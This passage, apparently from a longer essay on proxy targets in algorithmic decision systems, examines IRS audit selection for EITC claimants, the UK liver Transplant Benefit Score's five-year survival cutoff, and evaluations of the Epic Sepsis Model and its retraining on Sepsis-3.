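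The random audits also let the team simulate whom the IRS would have chosen under another objective. They treated the EITC claimants in the random sample as the whole population, ranked them, and selected the top 1.45%, the real audit rate for claimants. They ranked the returns by overclaimed refundable credits and, separately, by total underreported tax. For each ranking, they ran one version with the true amounts and one with predictions from a model that used largely the same information as the IRS.

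| Simulated ranking | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Audits finding any underreporting | Average underreported tax | Returns hiding business income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed credits, true amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% | 100% | $9,595 | 27.0% |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | 89.1% | $5,952 | 31.4% |
| Total underreported tax, true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% | 100% | $22,578 | 85.7% |
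| Total underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | 90.2% | $10,164 | 83.9% |

The actual audit rates were 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for others, close to those in the second row. If the objective were total underreported tax, the IRS would audit Black claimants less often than others. Audits selected by the two predicted rankings find some underreporting almost equally often, so the no-change rate, the agency's main measure of success, would barely differ between them. But the average audit uncovers 71% more unpaid tax when the objective is total underreported tax.

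The reversal occurs because each objective favors different kinds of error. People can overclaim a credit only up to its maximum, but they can hide any amount of income. The largest underpayments therefore come mostly from people with businesses who report so little income that they seem to qualify for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Large credit overclaims usually involve a child the taxpayer had no right to claim. Examiners found such errors on an estimated 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. One likely reason is that Black Americans have lower marriage rates, and an adult who lives with an unmarried partner often cannot claim the partner's child, even when helping to support the child.

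The results so far come from the researchers' models, and the IRS's own model remains secret, so Elzayn and colleagues checked whether the agency's audit choices resembled those of a system designed to find overclaimed credits. Their credit model produced nearly the same racial gap as the real audits. The real audits were also closely related to predicted credit overclaims, and much less closely to predicted total underreporting. Together with public statements about the programme's purpose, these findings are good evidence that the objective contributed to the gap.

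### The cost of a broader objective

Business income is expensive to check. The IRS spent an average of $369.70 auditing an EITC return with substantial business income and $23.09 auditing one without it. In the simulation, changing the predicted objective from credits to total tax raised the share of audits that went to such business returns from 3% to 93%. At those averages, the cost per audit rises from about $33 to about $345, while the unpaid tax found per audit rises by about $4,200. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, since the IRS does not collect everything its auditors find. But the gain still exceeded the added cost when the team used a higher cost estimate based on the hours spent on the random audits.

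Staffing is a more immediate obstacle. Business audits need more experienced examiners, so the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants at first. The team also ran a simulation that capped business returns at their current share of audits. With this cap, the total-tax objective selected more Black claimants than it did without it, but still fewer than the credit objective or the real system.

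Even an agency that pursues all unpaid tax has to choose between predicting whether someone owes tax and predicting how much they owe. Black and colleagues compared the two using the same random audits. They looked at income rather than race, and at all taxpayers rather than EITC claimants. A model that predicts whether someone has underreported by more than $200 gives equal weight to a $300 mistake and a $30,000 one. More flexible models of this type were more accurate, but they moved audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. Predicting the amount moved audits towards high incomes and brought in more revenue. Elzayn and colleagues found no sign that this choice explained the racial gap among EITC claimants.

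Another possible objective is to maximise the return on each dollar of audit spending. When Black and colleagues simulated this, nearly all the audits fell on lower-income taxpayers, because auditing them by mail is so cheap. By contrast, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* that an extra dollar of auditing yields more than $12 from the top tenth of earners and $5 from people with below-median incomes. The results may differ partly because Black and colleagues could count only auditors' recorded time, while Boning and colleagues had comprehensive internal accounts.

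### Policy priority or error

One defence is that the IRS targeted overclaimed credits deliberately. In 1997 House Republicans and the Clinton administration agreed to preserve the EITC's funding in exchange for tougher enforcement, and federal law requires agencies to measure their improper payments. IRS officials told GAO that high rates of improper payment call for more audits. The improper share of refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion, according to *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026). If the goal is to reduce that share, the IRS is right to rank returns by overclaimed credits, and the simulations show the policy's downsides but not a mistake in its objective.

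But Congress did not impose this priority. Elzayn and colleagues note that the law on improper payments effectively requires a minimum number of random audits but doesn't directly limit the IRS's freedom to change the number of ordinary ones. Since 2016, the IRS's own manual has defined fair enforcement partly as choosing returns by the likelihood of errors "across all areas of potential noncompliance". IRS officials also told the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration that they believed people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, whatever their demographic group (TIGTA, *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*, 2025). The comparison of claimants with equal underreporting shows directly that the IRS did not meet this standard.

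A deliberate policy can therefore be a misspecified objective, if the agency has committed itself to a broader goal than the one its system optimises for. But the manual refers to the likelihood of errors rather than their size, so it doesn't support maximising dollars either. In its *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity concluded that outside pressure over EITC overpayments had influenced how IRS staff set the audit algorithms.

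Some of the gap was an error even under a policy of pursuing overclaimed credits. If the IRS had known exactly who overclaimed credits and by how much, pursuing the largest overclaims would have produced a gap of 1.08 percentage points among claimants. The actual gap, on the same lower estimate, was 1.96 points. The researchers' credit model, which relied on predictions, produced a gap of 1.75 points. One probable cause is that the birth records the IRS uses to check family relationships were much more likely to lack the father's identity when the taxpayer claiming the child was Black. Correcting these errors would not require the IRS to change its priorities.

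### What the IRS has changed since 2023

The researchers released their working paper in January 2023. That May, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might face disproportionate audits. He added that staff were evaluating a change of objective, "optimizing on broader tax issues rather than focusing on EITC overclaims". In a second letter in September, the IRS (2023) reported that its internal work had validated the study's general findings. It had already adjusted how its risk scores used information about where children live. It also promised to conduct far fewer audits of refundable credits and to pilot two other selection methods and make the results public.

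The division that handles most EITC cases opened 183,607 EITC audits in fiscal 2023 and 86,521 in fiscal 2024, a fall of 53%. This spared many people an audit, but halving the number of audits without changing how the IRS selects them would leave the ratio between the audit rates of Black and other claimants unchanged.

Changes to the selection itself have been more modest. In 2024 the IRS replaced the model with 44 rules but kept the rest of the Dependent Database. In a trial, the new model had a lower no-change rate but also selected many people who sent no reply or an inadequate one, and GAO cautioned that it might still be biased. One of the two pilots keeps the old objective of finding ineligible credit claims but uses machine learning to do it. The other, which is closer to the study's proposal, has selected credit claimants for mail audits of their business expenses since August 2024.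 The IRS thought that concentrating on larger businesses might reduce the share of Black taxpayers among those selected.

TIGTA reported in May 2025 that neither pilot had produced results and that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. It expected preliminary results from the business pilot that June, but it is unclear whether it published them. In mid-2026 GAO still listed all six of its 2024 recommendations as open, including one to calculate the no-change rate without the unanswered audits. The latest IRS responses were from January 2025.

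The IRS has since lost many of the people who would do this work. In early 2025, its research and analytics unit, which estimates taxpayers' race, lost 63 employees who worked on AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). The IRS also opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. The remaining audits still fall mainly on the richest and poorest taxpayers (Hood, 2026, *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*). Figures by income cannot show whether the racial gap among EITC claimants has narrowed.

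## A liver allocation score that counted only five years of life

The UK has fewer donated livers than patients who need one. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that matches organs to patients, began offering many livers to whoever had the highest Transplant Benefit Score. The score estimates how much longer a patient would live with a particular liver than without a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists two aims: more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The score serves the first aim badly for younger patients because it ignores survival beyond five years. A patient group had pointed this out to NHS Blood and Transplant in 2015.

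### How the score works

Under the old rules, the local transplant centre got the first offer of a liver and gave it to its sickest suitable patient. Most centres judged sickness by UKELD, a formula based on a few blood tests. The new scheme ranks patients across the country. It covers livers donated after brain death, when the brain has stopped working but the heart is still beating.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation for hospital staff, describes how statisticians built the score from past records. One set of models predicts survival without a transplant, based on 4,519 people who joined the waiting list between 2006 and 2012. Another predicts survival after a transplant, based on 2,925 operations. Each set has separate versions for patients with and without liver cancer. Together, the models use 21 facts about the patient, such as age,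 diagnosis and blood results, and seven about the donor.

For each patient and each liver, the score is the area between two survival curves:

TBS = ∫₀¹⁸²⁶ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt

Here S₁(t) is the predicted probability that the patient is alive t days after receiving the liver, S₀(t) is the same probability without a transplant, and 1,826 is the number of days in five years. The result is the average number of days the patient gains within those five years. Someone who would live 30 years after the operation gets no more credit than someone who would live five years and a day.

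Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, quote the developers' explanation that they used a five-year cut-off because five-year data "were readily available" while longer follow-up was not. Five-year survival became a proxy for lifetime survival because it was easy to obtain, much as cost had become a proxy for illness.

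### Why the cut-off favours older patients

A modelling study published in 2024 calculated the score for patients of the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh. With a transplant, the median predicted survival within the five years was 1,599 days for patients aged 60 or over and 1,573 days for those aged 25 to 49. Without one, it was 263 days and 861 days. The gains are therefore

- aged 60 or over: 1,599 − 263 = 1,336 days
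- aged 25 to 49: 1,573 − 861 = 712 days.

The study's median scores, 1,317 and 706, differ slightly from those found by subtracting the median predictions, because subtracting two medians does not give the median difference. The older group leads by 624 days, and 598 of those days come from the difference in predicted survival without a transplant. Predicted survival with a transplant can hardly differ between the groups, because the score treats all recipients who live past five years alike, and about 85% do, according to Narayanan and colleagues. The score therefore ranks patients mostly by how soon they would die without a new liver.

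The service's own simulation had produced evidence of this before the launch. Its statisticians replayed 2013 under four allocation rules, with 1,287 people joining the list and 629 donors.

| Who gets the liver | Died or became too ill while waiting | Total patient-years of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Existing scheme | 93 | 4,581 |
| Patient with the shortest survival without a transplant | 48 | 5,187 |
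| Patient with the longest survival after a transplant | 95 | 4,779 |
| Patient with the largest difference between the two | 48 | 5,262 |

The last rule became the Transplant Benefit Score. Ranking by need alone (second row) prevented just as many deaths and produced 89% of the extra patient-years. The simulation was also unlikely to reveal the problem with the cut-off. Its best total is about four years per patient, which suggests that it, too, counted only the first five years. If so, it tested the score against much the same measure the score was designed to maximise.

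To see what counting more than five years would change, suppose doctors knew exactly how long two patients would live. A 62-year-old would live 1 year without a transplant and 12 years with one. A 30-year-old would live 4 years without a transplant and 25 years with one.

| Years counted | Gain for the 62-year-old | Gain for the 30-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
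| 15 | 12 − 1 = 11 | 15 − 4 = 11 |
| No limit | 12 − 1 = 11 | 25 − 4 = 21 |

With no time limit, the 30-year-old would rank higher, but the older patient would still rank higher with a ten-year limit. The 30-year-old would live three years longer than the older patient without the operation, so would gain more from it only by outliving the older patient by more than three years afterwards. A score that captured this would need well over a decade of follow-up, and few developers can wait that long for outcomes.

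The reversal may be less clear in practice than in the invented figures. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients with and without transplants over more than 12 years. The average gain was 4.93 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.43 at 30 to 49, 6.30 at 50 to 69 and 3.67 from 70 onwards. Patients in their fifties and sixties had no large lead over younger adults, but the youngest did not gain the most either. The comparison also stops at a fixed date, and patients who receive transplants may differ in other ways from those who don't.

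### The 2015 warning

PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a bile duct disease that doctors typically diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties. In *New Liver Offering Scheme Proposed* (March 2015), its representative, Walmsley, objected that the five-year limit "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger patients. She agreed that transplant benefit was in principle the best basis for allocation, but objected that the formula did not measure it.

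Because the scheme did not yet exist, she had no outcome data, but she could cite the service's own modelling, which predicted that fewer young people, cancer patients and PSC patients would receive livers in their first year on the list. She asked the service to assess the effect on younger patients and to schedule at least three checkpoints for changes in the first five years. Two months later, the service's Liver Advisory Group approved the scheme in principle. The service later planned a monitoring committee that included a patient group, but kept the five-year limit.

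### Cancer patients and the 2022 revision

The first fault to appear in real data was that few liver offers were going to patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, a cancer that starts in the liver. According to a paper from NHS Blood and Transplant, the monitoring committee had noticed this by November 2019, and the advisory group agreed to a review. Statisticians ran 14 simulations to compare possible corrections, and the service updated the score in October 2022.

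Five months later, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) publicly described what had gone wrong. Part of the evidence came from national reports, which showed that the score had rarely allocated livers to cancer patients in its first three years, excluding the months when it was suspended because of the pandemic. These patients were also 58% more likely than those with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated.

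In the other part, the researchers took simulated patients with chronic liver disease, added a tumour, and recalculated the score. The chance of an offer fell because the model predicted that cancer would lengthen a patient's survival without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues suggest this happened because developers had fitted separate models for cancer and non-cancer patients to different populations. Each model may look reasonable by itself, so the problem appears only when someone runs the same patient through both.

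### A patient with a calculator

Sarah Meredith joined the waiting list in July 2021 with a rare complication of cystic fibrosis. The Financial Times told her story in November 2023, in an investigation that Narayanan and colleagues recount. She learned by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. Then she found a web calculator that the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison, a co-author of the cancer study, had built with his team. Using it, she saw how heavily the score counted against younger patients.

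With a public calculator, anyone can change one input, such as age, keep the rest the same and see how the score changes. This requires no medical records or help from the operator, provided that someone outside has been able to reproduce the formula. But a calculator contains only the system's own predictions. It can show that a 30-year-old scores lower than an equally ill 65-year-old, but whether that is a mistake depends on the scheme's goal and on how long such patients actually live.

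BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* had already reported real waiting times that year. Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than those over 60. By 2023 the gap had grown to 156 days. The score was probably one cause, but the pandemic had also lengthened the list, and waiting times don't measure how many years of life anyone gained or lost.

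### The 2024 modelling study

Attia and several of his co-authors then examined age directly in the study that supplied the medians above. They had complete records for 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023 who were ill enough to qualify for the list. They combined these patients' real ages and blood results with synthetic data to calculate scores. Like the tax researchers, they wanted to see how the system treats people who are alike in the ways that matter.

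Older and younger patients were equally ill by three established measures, including UKELD, which had a median of 56 in both groups. Yet the older group's median allocation score was nearly twice as high. Some older patients with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for a transplant, could score high enough to make a liver offer likely, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The American scheme and Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in several European countries, did not prioritise by age.

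This is strong evidence about how the score treats age but weaker evidence of harm, because the study simulated the score's predictions and did not follow patients to see who received a liver or how long they lived. Patients with equal blood results may also face different risks, if older people die sooner than younger people at the same UKELD.

### What the monitoring reports measured

NHS Blood and Transplant had been publishing regular reports on the scheme. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, covers registrations, offers, and deaths or removals from the list within two years of joining it. It also covers survival at 90 days and one year after a transplant. These figures can show a rise in waiting-list deaths or failed operations. They cannot show whether the scheme gains as many years of life as possible, because they cover an even shorter period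 than the five years the score counts.

Waiting-list deaths were a particularly poor test of the five-year limit. The limit makes the score favour patients who are likely to die soon, so one would expect deaths to fall whether or not the limit is a mistake. A 30-year-old who spends three years too ill to work and then receives a liver does not add to the death count. The cancer fault was easier to notice because it affected offers by diagnosis and removals from the list, which the committee did track.

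The lack of warnings in the reports also reassured people. In September 2022, PSC Support's *Liver Transplants for PSC* (2022) told patients there was no reason to believe that the scheme put them at a disadvantage in the way some had heard, partly because the monitoring committee had raised no concern about them. Three years later, the charity described longer waits for PSC patients as a fact.

The 2025 report did contain one relevant signal, a significant change between periods in the ages of people receiving livers from brain-dead donors (p = 0.00066). But that change cannot establish who would have gained most, which depends on how long patients live without a transplant. Few people are still waiting after two years, as NHS Blood and Transplant acknowledged when it revised the score, so the records contain little of the later data needed for younger patients. Yet at least 131 of the 861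 days that the model predicts for a typical younger patient must fall after the second year.

This is a form of the selective labels problem. Once a patient receives a liver, nobody can observe how long they would have lived without it, and under the old rules centres chose the sickest patients first. A random audit would not be an acceptable solution, because it would mean withholding livers by lottery to see how long patients lived without them.

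### The case for keeping the score

The scheme's defenders can point to improved outcomes. Allen, Taylor and colleagues found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that waiting-list deaths fell significantly after the launch, patients lived longer from the date they joined the list, and survival after transplant did not worsen.

These results compare the new scheme with the old one, so they support the changes as a whole. National sharing began on the same day as the score, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that it accounts for some of the improvement. The later record is less clear. In the yearly groups since the launch, 6% to 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before the launch. The pandemic makes those years hard to compare.

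Younger patients also have other ways to get a liver. When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, the local transplant centre chooses the recipient. Centres can also choose patients for livers that others have declined. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, says the national scheme allocates only about half of all donor livers.

Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, had told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The transplant service replied that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score and another 285 through other routes. The 133 transplants disprove Trivedi's claim as he put it, but we can't tell whether that number is fair without knowing how many young patients were waiting and how ill they were.

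The 285 are also ambiguous, because counting transplants by every route may hide part of the score's effect. Where doctors choose the recipient, they can make up for a low score. PSC Support's *NLOS*, its 2025 response to the review of the scheme, calls this route "a lifeline" for some PSC patients.

*UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023) responded to critics of how the score treats cancer. According to a reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, the paper argues that young cancer patients have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. Stable livers could explain why cancer patients as a group survived longer on the waiting list, but not why adding a tumour to an otherwise identical patient should lengthen that patient's predicted life.

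The most important defence of the score is that the service's task was to prevent deaths on the waiting list, as its chief nurse, Olive McGowan, told BBC News. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society and a co-author of Prasad's letter, added that any change favouring one group would disadvantage another. If preventing deaths comes first, it is right to put the patients in most immediate danger at the top, and the five-year limit does little harm. A score without the limit could also keep sending livers to the young while older patients died, which some people would object to. But the service had promised more life-years as well as fewer deaths, and the score had the wrong objective for gaining life-years. The developers had justified the limit by the available data, not by a choice between these aims.

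### The 2025 review

The service formally reviewed the scheme in 2025. That April, in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked the service to look beyond five years, now that longer records existed, and to reconsider the weight given to age. They also wanted independent experts to check the algorithm and the score to account for patients' quality of life.

Besides lengthening the period, the review's draft report, to which PSC Support responded in September, proposed a simpler score based on need, including quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD. It recommended against using age as an unadjusted variable. Patients would be able to appeal against their priority and calculate it with a public tool. Those with certain diagnoses would receive standard extra points within a single system.

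Ranking patients by need would lose little in practice, since survival after the operation had barely affected the old score's ranking. But how the score treats age would matter more. A need score that still predicted much earlier deaths for older patients than for younger ones with the same blood results could reproduce the present gap.

The draft also noted that the service had left some agreed changes to the scheme unimplemented for more than five years. In November 2025, statisticians were studying the likely effects of the new recommendations, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). In the December 2025 to January 2026 issue of *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote both the cancer study and the age study, and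 Mumford heads the service's transplant statistics. It is unclear whether a new score came into use later in 2026.

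## A sepsis alarm whose definition of sepsis was changed

Doctors often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, but rarely about whether a patient has survived, which is what the liver score predicted. According to Seymour, Liu and colleagues, an international task force defined sepsis in 2016 as "life-threatening organ dysfunction due to a dysregulated host response to infection", meaning that the body's reaction to an infection starts to damage its own organs. No single test confirms sepsis, and early signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat have many other causes. But waiting for certainty is dangerous. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

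In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software to many American hospitals, released an alarm called the Epic Sepsis Model. Every 15 or 20 minutes it calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 for each hospital patient. When the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold, doctors and nurses see an alert. Hundreds of hospitals installed the first version, whose target was sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Epic later replaced that target, which was a poor fit for an early warning.

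### Sepsis as hospitals billed it

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified past sepsis cases from hospital bills and dated each one to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Both choices made the alarm's prediction target depend on what staff had noticed.

Suppose two patients develop sepsis at noon. One patient's doctor notices at once and orders antibiotics, so the recorded onset is noon. Nobody notices the other patient's sepsis until 10 p.m., so the recorded onset is 10 p.m. A model that gives six hours' warning of the recorded onset will raise the alarm for the neglected patient at 4 p.m., four hours after the sepsis began. If the hospital never recognises the sepsis, it never bills for it, and the patient is labelled in the training data as not having sepsis.

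Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers who evaluated the model, said it was "essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing" (Tech Brew, 2021). *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes the target differently, saying that Epic classified cases by lactic acid values. That target would also have depended on clinicians, because a patient has a lactic acid result only if someone orders the test.

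### The Michigan validation

The University of Michigan's hospital was an Epic customer, so its researchers could study the scores without the vendor's help, as Obermeyer's team had done. In 2021 they published an evaluation covering 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients. They identified sepsis using diagnostic criteria from Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rather than bills. By these criteria, 2,552 hospitalisations (7%) involved sepsis. The researchers counted only scores from before sepsis began.

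They measured how well the model ranked patients by the area under the curve, or AUC. Let S₁ be the score of a randomly chosen patient with sepsis and S₀ the score of a randomly chosen patient without it. Then

AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀).

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan team found 0.63, which means the model gave a patient who later developed sepsis a higher score than one who didn't in about 63 of every 100 such pairs, compared with 50 for random guessing.

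The AUC doesn't show how many alerts are false, because that also depends on the threshold and on how common sepsis is. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%), according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

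Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic said the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration, without the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. Epic said a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would give other doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also said the model was meant to find patients with sepsis who are hard to recognise, and that in real use it would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

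The choice of threshold is a weak defence of the alarm. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but raised the share of missed cases above 67%, and the threshold cannot explain the low AUC, which does not depend on it. The 183 patients are a better defence, because an alarm is meant to find such patients, but they were only 7% of the hospitalisations with sepsis.

Singh said of his disagreement with Epic, "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis." He did not accuse the company of miscalculating. An evaluation at another hospital supports him. Cull and colleagues, whose work Dutta's team cites, tested the first version against diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

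### How a doctor's suspicion enters the score

Changing the definition of sepsis still left a problem with timing. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. The order enters the patient's record, and at 10:15 the model's score jumps from 3 to 8. At 10:50 laboratory results show failing kidneys, and the patient meets the official criteria for sepsis. An evaluation that includes every score before 10:50 will count the jump as a correct prediction 35 minutes in advance, although the doctor had already ordered antibiotics.

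Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, call this label leakage. The first version was especially prone to it because its inputs included antibiotics. To measure the effect, they discarded every score that came after clinicians first showed they suspected sepsis by ordering antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In the example above, they would use the score of 3.

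They applied the method to 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. American quality rules encourage this by rewarding early treatment.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
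| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians showed any suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model appeared to perform well when it had access to the clinicians' actions and poorly when it didn't. Its AUC was 0.61 before clinicians ordered fluids but only 0.53 before they ordered blood cultures, which they tend to do when they already strongly suspect sepsis.

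Some of this decline would occur even in a model that didn't rely on clinicians' suspicion, because the record contains less information of any kind early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, leaving out clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for the Epic model. More than half of the Epic model's drop could thus be due to the difficulty of predicting earlier. Reliance on clinicians' suspicion is a plausible cause of the rest. Whatever the cause, the Epic model gave no useful early warning at this hospital.

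Two other evaluations also found that the alarm often came late. Ostermayer and colleagues studied 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston in 2023. Among patients with both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. In another evaluation of the first version, which EHRIntelligence reported, clinicians had typically acted 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the higher, more accurate thresholds.

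### Retraining on Sepsis-3

Epic had already replaced the model by then. It told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that it began work on version 2 in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and gave it to customers in August 2022. Dutta and colleagues date the release to November. Version 2's target was Sepsis-3, the task force's 2016 definition, which Epic said did not exist when it developed the first model.

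Researchers turn Sepsis-3 into a rule that a computer can apply to medical records. As Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, describe it, a patient must meet two conditions:

- Suspected infection. Clinicians have ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and given at least two doses of antibiotics, starting within a set period around the culture order.
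- Organ dysfunction. The patient's score on a standard scale of organ failure has changed by at least two points around that time.

This target no longer depends on billing practices and includes a direct measure of illness, but its first condition still consists of clinicians' decisions. A patient whose infection nobody suspects cannot count as a sepsis case, even if their organs are failing badly. This is a form of the selective labels problem, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the target excludes cases clinicians never treated.

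Epic also let each hospital retrain the model on its own records. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported that the first version's accuracy varied widely between hospitals and was lower where sepsis was more common. Local training can adjust for differences between hospitals' patients, but it may also fit the model more closely to local habits of ordering cultures and antibiotics, since those orders help define the target.

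### Version 2 in four health systems

Wong and colleagues evaluated version 2 on 227,091 encounters (hospital stays or emergency visits) in four health systems that had trained it locally. About 3.3% of the encounters met the Sepsis-3 criteria. To compare the sites fairly, they set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
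|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before the patient met the criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians showed suspicion | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians showed suspicion | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The second row uses a test similar to the one the first version had failed, and version 2's AUC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. On the same encounters, the first version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 before patients met the criteria. The warning times cover only the cases version 2 caught.

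It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the new target, because Epic changed the type of model and the training data at the same time. When Optum and Obermeyer's team repaired the hospital risk score, they changed only the target. The comparison also favours version 2, because the researchers judged both versions by the definition of sepsis that Epic had used to train version 2 but not version 1.

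There are two other reasons for caution. Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if a patient had no blood count yet, which removed 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the study. Clinicians also saw version 2's alerts. If an alert prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, those orders could help get the patient counted as a sepsis case, and the alert would then count as correct. This effect was probably small, because Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the switch, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version.

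False alarms remain the main practical problem. At the same thresholds, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that a standard evaluation can understate this burden. They tested version 2 without local training on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

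Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to reduce the burden. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because muting after early false alarms suppressed later correct ones.

According to TechTarget, Epic responded in 2026 to a review of sepsis-model studies by pointing out that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. But in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version, compared with 95 using version 2.

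### One model, three definitions

Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. They ran it silently, so its alerts could not influence treatment. They evaluated the same scores against three definitions of sepsis. Besides Sepsis-3, they used SEP-1, Medicare's standard for reporting hospital quality, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the CDC designed to track sepsis across the population.

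| Definition | Sepsis cases found | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The last column uses thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms. The model ranked patients best by SEP-1, although the hospitals had trained it on Sepsis-3. Its alerts were most often correct by Sepsis-3, partly because more than twice as many patients meet that definition. A hospital could reasonably prefer either result.

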